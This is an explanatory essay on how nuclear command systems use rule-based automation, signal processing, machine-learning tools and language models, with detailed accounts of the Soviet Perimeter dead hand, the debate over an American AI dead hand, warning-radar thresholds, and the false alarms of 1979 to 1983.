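# Rule-based nuclear automation and frontier AI: telling them apart in debates about nuclear risk

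## What nuclear command systems automate and with what technology

A nuclear command system is the set of people, sensors, communications and procedures by which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends the order. Specialists call it NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. Machines have done part of this work since the 1950s, when the United States began feeding air-defence radar data into large computers. In current debates, "AI" can mean almost any of this machinery, including the retaliation logic of the late Soviet Union, radar signal filters, software trained to recognise missile launchers in photographs, and the language models behind today's chatbots. These technologies work and fail in different ways, so a claim that a state is "putting AI into nuclear command" means little unless it is clear which one is involved.

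Command systems also differ widely between states. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, cite an estimate of more than 200 separate ground, air and space systems for the United States. India and Pakistan run smaller, more centralised arrangements, with command hubs close to the political leadership. Most of the detail that follows is about the American system because far more about it is public.

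### The four jobs

Two conflicting demands shape any nuclear command system. In the United States, according to *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never work otherwise. Official US policy divides nuclear command into five functions, but four jobs are enough to examine what machines do: detecting an attack, assessing it, deciding, and transmitting the order.

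Detection is almost entirely automated. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a rocket engine, and radars track the missile in flight. Unaided operators could not find a launch in cluttered radar returns, so the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a radar network that the United States designed in the mid-1950s, filtered the returns automatically. By the 1970s, Defense Support Program satellites were similarly separating missile plumes from the background in infrared data. When a reading passes a preset threshold, the system generates an alert. According to Saltini and colleagues, in the United States at least two independent sensor systems must pick up the threat first.

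Assessment means working out whether an alert reflects a real attack, what the detected objects are, and where and when they will land. Software classifies the alert under preset protocols, calculates each missile's trajectory and time to target, and compares the tracks with intelligence databases. Officers then hold scripted conference calls to discuss the warning data and, if the evidence of an attack grows stronger, the response. Hays puts the warning time for an intercontinental attack at 15 to 30 minutes. For missiles launched from submarines or from within the region, it may be only a few minutes.

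In the United States, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. A military aide carries a briefcase with the war plans, and the president chooses among prepared options and uses codes from a card to prove their identity. Automation at this stage consists of software that quickly lays out the options and their consequences.

The fourth job is transmitting the order. Once a human has decided to launch, pre-programmed software can compose the launch message, a short encrypted code that also proves the order is genuine. The message travels by several routes at once, including satellite links and very-low-frequency radio, which reaches submarines under water. Two people at the receiving end must independently confirm the order, and most US weapons have electronic locks that open only with the right code.

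### Retaliation when the leadership is silent

A second strike is retaliation by a state that has already absorbed a nuclear attack. Deterrence depends heavily on the ability to carry one out, because an adversary who expects retaliation has little to gain from attacking first. Both the weapons and some means of ordering their use must survive the attack, because even a hidden submarine is no deterrent if its crew cannot receive orders.

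A state's plan for when to retaliate affects which job it most wants to speed up. A state that plans to launch on warning, before anything has exploded, must detect and assess an attack quickly and accurately. One that plans to ride out the attack can use slower sensors, but it needs a decision-maker and a radio link that survive. Hays notes that the United States deliberately leaves its choice unclear.

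Designers also have to decide what happens when a crew loses contact with the leadership. Under a fail-safe arrangement the crew does nothing, while under a fail-deadly arrangement the loss of contact leads towards launch. (Hays uses "fail-deadly" more loosely, for any design meant to guarantee retaliation after an attack on the leadership.) A dead hand is a system meant to secure retaliation after the leaders have died or lost contact with their forces. The standard example is the Soviet Perimeter system, in service since 1985 and now Russian.

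None of this requires a machine, because leaders can use pre-delegation, which gives subordinates the authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. Britain has a similar arrangement in its "letters of last resort", in which the prime minister leaves instructions for the captains of the country's missile submarines in case all communications fail. What the captains do then depends on what the prime minister wrote. In a looser American example from June 1950, Curtis LeMay, who commanded the US bomber force, made a covert agreement with the general in charge of the base that stored the bombs. LeMay's command would take them over if an attack came and contact with the president and the alternate air force headquarters failed.

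LeMay later said he doubted he would have retaliated if Washington had been the only city hit, though he would not have waited until half the country was gone. He might therefore have held back even after the agreement's condition was met, because of a judgement about scale that the agreement did not include. Delegating to a machine is different because it would have acted once the same condition was met.

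A person may not always be the safer choice. Onderco and Zutt, in Clingendael Spectator's *Will humans and/or machines save us from nuclear doomsday?* (2021), point out that sceptics of automation tend to assume a cautious human, whereas behavioural research finds that some people take more risks when every outcome looks bad. An officer with pre-delegated authority might use it wrongly, and the conditions set for a machine might be met in a situation its designers never imagined.

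### Four technologies

The most useful way to tell the technologies apart is to ask where a machine's behaviour comes from, what inputs it takes, and whether anyone could list in advance everything that would trigger it.

A rule-based system follows conditions its designers wrote in advance. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as "if-then" reasoning and give aircraft autopilots and the control systems of nuclear power plants as examples. The inputs are usually few and definite, such as whether a link is up or a timer has run out, so an inspector can list every combination that leads to action. With five yes-or-no inputs, for example, there are only 2⁵ = 32 possible states to check. But the inspector can't list every event in the world that might produce one of those states. A blast sensor may trip because an ammunition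 depot has exploded, and the system will then follow its rule correctly even though there was no nuclear explosion.

Signal processing applies fixed mathematical operations to sensor data to separate a target from noise. Engineers worked out these operations by hand from physics and statistics. The input is a continuous stream of measurements, such as infrared brightness or radar echoes. In the simplest case, the processor subtracts the expected background, which leaves a signal *s*, and raises a flag whenever *s* exceeds a threshold *T*. A higher *T* means fewer false alarms but more missed launches. Anyone with the design documents can look up *T*, but sunlight at certain angles may push *s* above it, as a rocket can.

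Developers of machine-learning decision support train software on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. A training procedure adjusts the software until its outputs fit the examples. The trained software classifies, predicts or recommends, and a person makes the decision. It can take in images, sensor tracks or maintenance records, and its output is probabilistic. For example, it might identify an object as a mobile launcher with a score of 0.93. An operator can set the score at which an alarm sounds, but nobody can list all the inputs that will reach that score, and the boundary can fall in odd places. *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* (Rautenbach, 2022) describes a program that had been trained to win consistently at Atari video games but failed when one or two stray pixels appeared on the screen. Training is harder for nuclear uses because the record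 lacks real attacks, so much of the data has to be simulated.

The best-documented example in nuclear warning is Pathfinder, which the North American air-defence command uses to merge data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes Pathfinder and image-recognition software that monitors mobile launchers.

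A frontier language model is one of the most capable current general-purpose models, trained on very large amounts of text and other data. Like a classifier, it is a product of machine learning, but it will attempt nearly any task a user can put into words, rather than just one. Its input is open-ended and might be a question, a stack of diplomatic cables or a photograph. Its output may be a summary, an argument, computer code or, if someone has connected it to other software, a command to that software. Its triggers cannot be listed, because the same request in different words may produce a different answer. The nuclear uses under public discussion are mostly advisory. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) argues that the US military should use language models to understand how a crisis might escalate, but warns that reducing human involvement in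 launch decisions would probably do more harm than good.

Real command systems mix these technologies, and even specialists sometimes label them inconsistently. Mishra and Reiner mention missile warning as "rule-based AI" in a paragraph headed "Traditional Machine Learning". They also class expert systems, which are programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning, as deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. They then describe these systems as improving with experience. A system can be deterministic between updates and still learn, but readers need to know whether it learns in order to judge whether anyone can check its behaviour in advance.

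| Technology | Detecting | Assessing | Deciding | Transmitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based system | Alert only if two independent sensor systems agree | Preset protocols for classifying and escalating alerts | Dead-hand conditions of the Perimeter kind | Software that composes the launch message after a human decision |
| Signal processing | Satellite processing that picks out missile plumes | Calculation of trajectory and time to target from radar tracks | – | – |
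| Machine-learning decision support | Image recognition that monitors mobile launchers | Pathfinder's merged sensor picture | Proposed: software that recommends responses | Proposed: automatic rerouting of messages around jammed links |
| Frontier language model | – | Proposed: summaries of intelligence reports and diplomatic messages | Proposed: analysis of how a crisis might escalate | – |

Most of the established examples are in the upper rows, and most of the proposals are in the lower rows. Only one entry under "deciding" goes beyond advice, and it uses the oldest and simplest technology.

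### Technology and authority

How advanced a technology is doesn't determine how much authority it holds. Engineers could wire a relay, an electrical switch that closes when current reaches its coil, between a timer and a launch transmitter so that it closes if nobody resets the timer for a day. The relay would hold launch authority because no person acts after it, even though it contains no software. A frontier language model that condenses the night's intelligence reports into two pages for an analyst can't launch anything, even if it is the most advanced technology in the building.

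Systems also differ in how much authority they have. A machine may inform a person, recommend an action, carry out a person's decision, or act without anyone's approval. Hays grades the risk of nuclear AI largely along these lines, rating maintenance scheduling as low risk, software that sorts and ranks information for commanders as medium, and carrying out a strike without human authorisation as high. The medium rating reflects the possibility that such software may bias commanders' decisions. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, likewise sees potential gains in maintenance and operational planning, and treats meaningful human control over nuclear decisions as a first principle.

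There is reason to expect the simplest machines to have authority over the most serious decisions. Hruby and Miller report that the specialists Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green think AI in nuclear systems will probably be rule-based because the consequences of failure would be so severe. A government that gives a machine any part of a launch decision will want to know exactly when the machine will act, and it can't be sure of that with a trained model.

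A serious objection to drawing the line at authority is that a tool with no power to launch may still influence the person who has it. Jack Shanahan, a retired US general, warns in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that AI throughout the command system may create false confidence in the information that reaches leaders. Hays makes a related point about speed, citing the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a case where automation displaced deliberation. Both are right that formal authority understates influence. A summary that omits the one doubtful radar reading could matter enormously in a ten-minute crisis. But the person reading that summary can still telephone the radar station, if there is time, whereas the relay on its timer allows no such check. A description of any system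 should therefore cover both what the machine is authorized to do and how much room it leaves people to intervene.

### Five questions for any claim of nuclear automation

1. Which job does the machine do? Automated detection is more than half a century old and every launch-on-warning posture depends on it. Automated deciding would be a far larger step, and headlines often run the two together.

2. With what technology? The label is a poor guide, so go by where the behaviour comes from: written rules, fixed mathematics, or training on data.

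3. What is the trigger? For a rule-based system there should be a list of conditions, even if it is secret. For a trained classifier, ask what score sets off an alarm and what happens after that. A language model has no fixed trigger of its own, so the thing to look for is the software or the person that acts on its output.

4. Who or what acts last? Follow the chain to the final point at which something could still stop the launch. If a person stands there, it matters whether they have the authority, the information and the minutes to refuse.

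5. What shows that anyone has built it? Proposals, contracts, laboratory tests and equipment in service are different kinds of evidence. Saltini and colleagues expect the next version of a US Navy data link to include AI, but they infer this from official statements of priorities; the manufacturer's own description doesn't mention AI. They also think it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI into nuclear command is under way, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the US nuclear weapons laboratories and the department that runs them. What those companies have announced is research and model testing, which is some distance from a place in the chain of command.

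## How a rule-based retaliation system works

Perimeter is the best-documented dead hand, and its rules fit on half a page. The Soviet Union began developing it in 1974 and put it into service in January 1985. Nearly everything publicly known about how it works comes from a handful of former Soviet officers and designers and the Western researchers and journalists who interviewed them. Their accounts agree on most of the steps but conflict on whether a crew must make the final decision to launch or the machinery can launch on its own.

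### Why the Soviet Union wanted it

In the second half of the 1960s, the Soviet government set up a commission to settle a dispute between rival missile bureaus over what to build. The commission recommended that the country plan to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains why this plan was preferred to launch on warning. Soviet radars stood on Soviet territory and would have detected incoming missiles too late to give the leaders much time. American missiles of the 1970s also weren't accurate enough to destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos. The Soviet Union could therefore wait until after an attack to retaliate, but a strike on Moscow might kill everyone authorized to order retaliation.

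Assured retaliation could also make a false alarm less dangerous. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who helped develop Perimeter, said that a leader who received an unconfirmed warning could switch the system on and wait, because retaliation would follow even if the leader died. *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, Barrett's study for the RAND Corporation, applies the same reasoning to the generals, who had less reason to press for a pre-emptive attack or a launch on warning if they trusted Perimeter.

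This may explain why the Soviet Union kept the system secret. A deterrent that the adversary has never heard of can't deter, as the title character of *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) points out, but a secret system can still reassure the officers who know about it. According to Podvig, documents from the 1980s show that Soviet officials considered switching on an automatic mode in a period of threat and telling the adversary they had done so. The idea did not win enough support among the leadership.

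Princeton University's *Bruce Blair Memorial Lecture* (2023) describes Perimeter as less of a hair trigger than the American launch-on-warning posture, because Perimeter requires nuclear explosions on Russian soil. A satellite false alarm like the one in September 1983 might have led Soviet leaders to switch the system on, but the alarm could not have set it off.

### From activation to launch

According to Podvig, Soviet missiles could not physically carry out a launch order in peacetime. The leadership first had to send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order. After a warning of attack, the duty officer at the General Staff, the military high command, would set up a conference call, probably with the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they sent the preliminary command from terminals in briefcases. They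 could do so on fairly weak evidence because the command did not itself launch missiles. It also gave a reserve command post permission to order a launch itself if certain conditions held.

Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) describes the same step as a "fail deadly" message that the General Staff sends to a radio bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow. The message contains part of the unlock codes, which the General Staff otherwise keeps to itself so that nobody lower down can launch without authority.

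Once the system is on, it monitors a network of sensors for light, radioactivity, ground shock and a jump in air pressure. Requiring signals from several kinds of sensor rules out many non-nuclear causes, because an earthquake shakes the ground without a flash and a conventional explosion leaves no radioactivity. If the sensors register a nuclear explosion, the system checks whether its links to the General Staff still work. A working link suggests that someone with authority is alive. If the links have failed, the system transfers launch authority to the people on duty in a hardened bunker, bypassing every commander in between.

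The last step is to get the order to the missiles, even if the usual cables and radio masts no longer exist. Blair describes a buried low-frequency antenna that sends the order, with unlock codes, to rocket sites up to 600 miles away. The rockets record the order, launch themselves and broadcast it for about 30 minutes as they fly over the missile fields. Missiles that receive the signal can fire without action by their local crews.

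Yarynich gave the conditions to the journalist Nicholas Thompson for a 2009 article in *Wired*. With the launch step added, they run roughly as follows:

1. IF no senior leader has switched the system on, THEN do nothing.
2. IF the system is on AND the sensors indicate a nuclear explosion on national territory, THEN test the links to the General Staff.
3. IF the links work AND a set time (probably between 15 minutes and an hour) passes with no further sign of attack, THEN shut down.
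4. IF the links are dead, THEN give launch authority to the bunker crew.
5. IF the crew orders a launch, THEN fire the command rockets.

The route to a launch therefore has four conditions:

launch = activation AND explosion AND dead links AND crew's order

If the system didn't require the crew's order, it would be fully automatic. Engineers wrote all of these rules by hand and none came from training data, although Engadget called the system an AI in the title of *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*.

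The Soviet military rehearsed the sequence on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two missiles fired 40 minutes apart. As Blair reconstructed it, the General Staff activated the system from a simulated war room in Leningrad. The radio station near Moscow then sent a launch order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. From space, that rocket relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew from its silo to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. The tracking is good evidence that the relay worked, but much weaker evidence about who or what formed the order. American sensors could detect the two rockets but not what happened inside the radio station, so Blair had to rely on the interviews for that part.

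### Does the crew decide?

In the most automated version, which Blair described in 1993, a small team has to be present to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and the rest of the apparatus is "totally automated". The Independent reported at the time that other specialists thought this unlikely but by no means impossible. Smith (2009), in *the dead hand*, describes a similar system, with a computer at the centre that waits for evidence of an attack.

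David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the Cold War arms race, gave a different account in 2009. In it, three duty officers in a deep, globe-shaped bunker must decide whether to launch the command rockets. Hoffman said Soviet designers had drawn up a fully automatic version and thought it crazy. Thompson's article also has a human at the last step. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's summary of the article, authority passes to a single man in a hidden bunker with a launch button.

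Senior Soviet figures contradicted each other when an American defence contractor, BDM, interviewed them in the early 1990s:

- Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said that Russia had a system, for use only in a crisis, that would launch all its missiles automatically when sensors detected light, radioactivity and overpressure.
- Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the General Staff on doctrine, said that the military had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous.
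- Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official responsible for arms policy, said that the dead hand was "definitely operational" by the early 1980s but not completely automatic.
- Viktor Surikov, from a leading missile research institute, said that designers had produced an automatic system and that Marshal Sergey Akhromeyev had turned it down, on the advice of Korobushin.

Some of this conflict may come from different uses of the name "dead hand". Danilevich and Surikov could truthfully say that the Soviet Union never fielded one if they meant a system that launches with no human decision, and Katayev could truthfully say that it did if he meant the whole apparatus of sensors, bunkers and rockets. Korobushin's statement is harder to reconcile with the others, especially because Surikov names him as an opponent of the automatic design.

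Later evidence suggests that the system relied on a human crew. By 2007, Blair had begun calling it "semi-automatic". Podvig concludes from Soviet documents that the command system never operated in the automatic mode, so someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation. Documents from the time are stronger evidence on this point than recollections from the 1990s. But Podvig says that no outsider knows how much freedom the operators of the reserve command post would have had.

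The agreement between recent accounts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they share sources. Much of what outsiders believe about Perimeter comes from the recollections of one well-placed officer, Yarynich. Podvig takes the conditions for a launch by the reserve post partly from Yarynich's 2003 book. Thompson interviewed Yarynich, and Barrett's outline draws on Blair, Yarynich, Podvig, Hoffman and Thompson. Dill (2015), in *C3*, notes that even the online version of Yarynich's book is a scan of Blair's copy.

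Russian officials have since confirmed that the system exists, but have not settled the matter. Sergey Karakayev, who commanded the missile forces, told a newspaper in 2011 that Perimeter was operational. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, said in 2018 that it was working and had been improved. According to a translation on the blog Russian Defense Policy, Yesin also cautioned that by the time Perimeter acts, Russia will have few weapons left and can launch only the missiles that survived the first strike.

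People most likely take the final step, though how freely they may refuse is unknown. If the crew have orders to launch whenever the panel shows that the conditions hold, they add little to the machine's decision. If they may refuse, Perimeter is closer to pre-delegation, in which the machine determines when they receive authority to launch but they decide whether to use it. Even then, Barrett points out, the operator would have little to judge by beyond the system's own report of an explosion and a broken link.

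### An American relay that needed an order

The United States also built rockets to broadcast launch orders. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* describes the Emergency Rocket Communications System, a radio transmitter on top of a rocket, at first a Blue Scout and later a modified Minuteman missile. In a nuclear attack, the Air Force could launch the rocket over the missile fields to broadcast a launch message to the crews below. The Air Force introduced the system in 1963 and retired it after President George H. W. Bush took the bombers and some of the land-based missiles off round-the-clock alert in 1991.

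The American hardware closely resembled Perimeter's, but a person had to give the order to use it, and no combination of explosions and broken communication links could trigger that order. If the missile crews were dead, backup equipment in their launch centres might have received the code and carried out the launch without them, so even the American system could have been highly automated after the order was given.

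A similar confusion arose over today's Minuteman III missiles, which a magazine report made sound like a dead hand. Their crews must respond to a prompt from the launch equipment every six hours. If they are ten minutes late, the report said, the missiles "assume" that their operators are dead and start looking for a launch command from an aircraft. The War Zone explains that the equipment would still need a valid launch code from outside, and that other launch centres can answer for the silent one. A missed prompt therefore opens another route for a launch order, which a human must still give.

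The United States prepared for the possible loss of its leaders mainly by giving authority to other people. Blair wrote that American commanders had long held authority to order retaliation if they lost communications with national leaders and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil, conditions much like those that trigger Perimeter. He called this the American version of the doomsday machine, with "less technical gadgetry".

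### When two safeguards fail together

Perimeter's main protection against a mistaken launch is that it requires both a detected explosion and a broken communications link. This protection is weaker if the same problem can make both signals wrong.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that in any crisis in which the system is on, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false detonation signal and a 1 in 100 chance that the links fail although nobody has attacked the leadership. If these failures are independent, the chance of both is

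1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

or once in 100,000 crises. The general rule, however, is

P(both) = P(false detonation signal) × P(links fail, given a false detonation signal)

The second factor is 1 in 100 only if the cause of the false signal has no effect on the links. If every such cause also cuts the links, the factor is 1, and the risk rises a hundredfold to 1 in 1,000. The table shows some cases in between and the effect of making the links ten times more reliable against unrelated faults.

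| Share of false detonation signals whose cause also cuts the links | Risk per crisis | Risk with links ten times more reliable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 5% | about 1 in 17,000 | about 1 in 20,000 |
| 50% | about 1 in 2,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Even a 5% share makes the system about six times more dangerous than simple multiplication suggests. It also makes improving the links, the obvious remedy, nearly useless, because most of the danger then comes from events that destroy them.

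If the crew refused half the time, their decision would lower the worst case from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. But the crew would not be an independent safeguard, because their panel would show the same false signals.

Barrett suggests several possible shared causes. In one scenario, terrorists set off a nuclear weapon in the Moscow region during a crisis with the United States. The blast trips the sensors and cuts the links, and the official in the bunker, who has felt the shock, sees every indication of an attack. An attack by another country, such as China, could be worse because it would probably combine explosions with strikes on communications. In both cases, the sensors work correctly and a nuclear explosion has occurred. The error is assuming that an explosion followed by silence means the United States has attacked.

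Barrett also mentions meteorites, which seem a weaker candidate. About eight a year explode worldwide with the energy of at least a kiloton of TNT. The area within 100 kilometres of Moscow is about one 16,000th of the Earth's surface, so one should explode there roughly every 2,000 years, and Perimeter would have to be on at the time. A cyberattack that cuts the links is easier to imagine in a crisis, but by itself it meets only one of the conditions.

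Because the logic is fixed, an auditor with the design documents could inspect much of the system. They could confirm that no path to launch skips activation, see how many sensors must agree, and find out how long a link must be silent before it counts as dead. They could also look for gaps. For example, the five rules above do not cover what happens if the links work and more explosions follow, or if a link comes back after authority has passed to the crew. The real system presumably has rules for both cases, which an auditor could look up.

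The auditor could not work out the chance of a shared cause from the same documents, because it depends on events outside the machine. According to Podvig, Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be only about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Engineers can reach such a figure by testing components and multiplying their failure rates, but the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. The calculation would also leave out an attack on Moscow by the wrong enemy, because that is not a component failure.

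### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists and retired military officers, argued in the online magazine *War on the Rocks* that the United States needed a dead hand of its own. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) sets out their case. Hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and military AI were reducing the time a president had to respond to an attack, and Lowther and McGiffin thought this was weakening adversaries' belief that the United States would retaliate. They discussed other remedies, including stronger second-strike forces and a policy of pre-emption, but clearly preferred a system "based on artificial intelligence, with predetermined response decisions".

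The system Lowther and McGiffin proposed was different from Perimeter, despite the name. Its "predetermined response decisions" would be rules, but they would act on an AI system's judgement about whether an attack was under way. They wrote that "the system itself would determine the response based on its own assessment" of the threat. It would not necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion, the condition that makes Perimeter slower to fire than a launch-on-warning posture, so a sufficiently convincing false alarm could be enough to start a war. The trigger would also be much harder to audit, as with any trained system.

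Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military innovation, raised three objections in Field's article. The first was that people tend to trust automated systems even when they have said they won't. In one study, pilots had told researchers that they would not act on an automated engine-fire warning without corroboration. In the simulator they acted on one anyway, and afterwards reported corroborating evidence that had never existed. Horowitz's second objection was the lack of real attacks to train a system on. His third was that a country whose second-strike forces can survive an attack has less need to react quickly. Lowther and McGiffin replied that a second strike means a first strike has already happened somewhere.

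A longer reply, *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019), disputes the claim that new weapons have shortened the time a president has to respond. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is hard to track, but over a long distance it is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so leaders would have more time to move or give orders. The nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo can threaten ports but is of little use against a command post in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast could reach Washington with little warning, but they could also do so during the Cold War. If O'Brien is right about the weapons, most of the case for an automated response fails, however well the system would work.

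O'Brien also doubted that a machine could cope with the information available in a crisis. Lowther and McGiffin had pointed to the success of computers at the board game Go, but in Go the position of every piece is known. In a war, an adversary feeds false data to the sensors and attacks the networks that carry the real data. AI systems have become far better at handling ambiguous material since 2019, which weakens part of the objection. Missing data is still a problem, because even a very capable system cannot recover a radar track that never reached it.

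O'Brien did want automation in intelligence work. In 1962 American intelligence had photographs of the Soviet cargo ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a naval base that stored nuclear warheads and, later, unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis ended. With software that matched such photographs quickly, they could have warned American leaders, who were planning to bomb and invade the island, that warheads might already be there.

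Lowther and McGiffin renewed their call in the same magazine in 2024, under the title *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. O'Brien proposed much less exotic alternatives: mobile command posts, letters of last resort for submarine captains, and mid-air refuelling for the next Air Force One, so that a president could stay in the air longer and keep giving orders.

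## How warning systems detect an attack, with fixed thresholds or trained classifiers

Perimeter's sensors react to nuclear explosions, but a state that plans to launch on warning, or wants the kind of dead hand Lowther and McGiffin proposed, has to detect missiles in flight. Radars and infrared satellites have done this for decades using fixed mathematical rules, which handle random noise very well. The best-known false alarms came from other kinds of error, which a trained classifier would not necessarily eliminate.

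### From measurement to track

A warning radar sends out pulses and measures the power that comes back. Its computer divides the sky into cells, each covering a small range of distances and directions, and records the power in each cell on every scan. An infrared satellite measures heat instead. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the American Defense Support Program satellites, which sweep a line of about 6,000 detectors across the image of the Earth every ten seconds.

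The next step is to filter out the background. Rocket exhaust consists mainly of hot water vapour and carbon dioxide, which radiate strongly at certain wavelengths. The same gases in the atmosphere are cold and absorb sunlight at those wavelengths, so the Earth looks fairly dark. Forden and colleagues believe that Soviet satellites used a narrow band at either 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres. But the air also hides the missile at first. For a satellite looking towards the edge of the Earth, the exhaust becomes visible only at an altitude of 10 to 15 kilometres in the 2.7-micrometre band and 30 to 40 kilometres in the 4.3-micrometre band. The designers accepted that the satellites would miss roughly the first minute of flight in return for fewer false alarms.

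The processor then compares what remains with a threshold and counts any reading above it as a hit. One hit proves little, so the processor checks later scans for more hits in places a missile could have reached. If they line up, it joins them into a track, from which it can estimate where the object came from and where it will land. The American system also compares satellite data with the recorded infrared signatures of earlier Soviet missiles, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980).

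### Setting the threshold

In the standard textbook case, the noise power *x* in a radar cell follows an exponential distribution, so small values are common and large ones quickly become rare. If the mean noise power is μ, the chance that noise alone exceeds a threshold *T* is

P(x > T) = e^(−T/μ)

Suppose the designers will accept one false hit per million cells. Then

e^(−T/μ) = 10⁻⁶, so T = μ × ln(10⁶) ≈ 13.8μ

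To limit false hits to an average of one per million cells, a radar's detection threshold has to be about 13.8 times the mean noise. A radar that scans a million cells every ten seconds will still produce an average of 8,640 false hits a day.

Raising the threshold further would cause the system to miss more real missiles. If a missile's echo fluctuates from scan to scan and averages 20 times the noise, echo and noise together average 21μ, and the chance of a hit on any one scan is e^(−13.8/21), or about 52%. Doubling the threshold would almost eliminate false hits but cut the chance of detecting the missile on each scan to about 27%.

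Requiring confirmation works better. The computer can wait for a second hit on the next scan, in the same cell or one of the eight around it, and then a third under the same rule. Noise on one scan is independent of noise on the next, so the probabilities of a false hit on each scan multiply.

| Hits required on consecutive scans | Average time between false tracks from random noise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds |
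| 2 | 13 days |
| 3 | 3,900 years |

The missile must also produce three hits in a row to pass the test, and the chance of that is only about 14%. Designers can relax the rule to three hits in five scans, for example, which raises the missile's chance of passing to 53% but also lets through more false tracks.

These figures are valid only if the noise is independent from scan to scan. As with Perimeter's two conditions, the probabilities can't simply be multiplied if the hits share a cause. If random noise causes the first hit, the chance of another on the next scan is about nine in a million. But if the first hit comes from a real bright object, such as a sunlit cloud, that chance is close to 1, and further hits show only that the cloud is still there.

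### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

The Soviet Union brought its Oko warning satellites into its command system in 1983. Their orbits let them view the American missile fields at a grazing angle. This was meant to make a rising missile stand out against black space, while reflected sunlight would have to cross a long stretch of absorbing air. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, a warning centre south of Moscow received a report of a missile launch from the United States, and then of four more.

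Forden and colleagues worked out that a line from the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have continued to the sun. Clouds usually scatter light in all directions, but near the equinox the sun, the clouds and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted as mirrors. High clouds would also have had little air above them to absorb the light. The apparent launches came one after another, probably because different clouds began to reflect. It is still a guess that there were high clouds over Montana that day, though the Soviet response fits it. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup, so that at least one of the two views would always be free of reflections.

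Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* that a target had to pass "28 or 29 security levels" before the alarm sounded. If all those checks used light collected by one satellite, they were closer to repeated checks of the same data than to 28 independent tests.

Petrov told TIME he put the chance of a real attack at 50-50, but he reported a false alarm. His reasons came mostly from outside the satellite data. He expected an American attack to be massive and thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. A separate group of operators also told him they had registered no missiles, though under the protocol only the computer readout counted. His first reason was sound in 1983, but it would have led him to dismiss a real five-missile attack. How close the alarm came to causing a war is uncertain. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have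 gone to the General Staff automatically, and they could not establish who had authority to launch at the time.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

American officers often had to assess doubtful warnings. Between January 1979 and June 1980, by Hart and Goldwater's count, they held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. They also held four threat assessment conferences, which bring in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but no missile attack conference, the final stage, which brings in the president.

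Real objects led to two of those four conferences. On 3 October 1979, a radar picked up a spent rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and the system reported a missile from a submarine off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, took the call at four in the morning and, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the projected path of one seemed to reach the United States.

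On 9 November 1979, NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command responsible for missile warning, was testing software on its live computer system when simulated attack data got into the operational displays and caused an alarm. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not on board. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told first of 250 missiles and then of 2,200, and was a minute from calling President Carter when he learned that other warning systems showed nothing.

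Many accounts, including Forden and colleagues', blame someone who loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the "wrong tape" story a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, the computer or both had been at fault.

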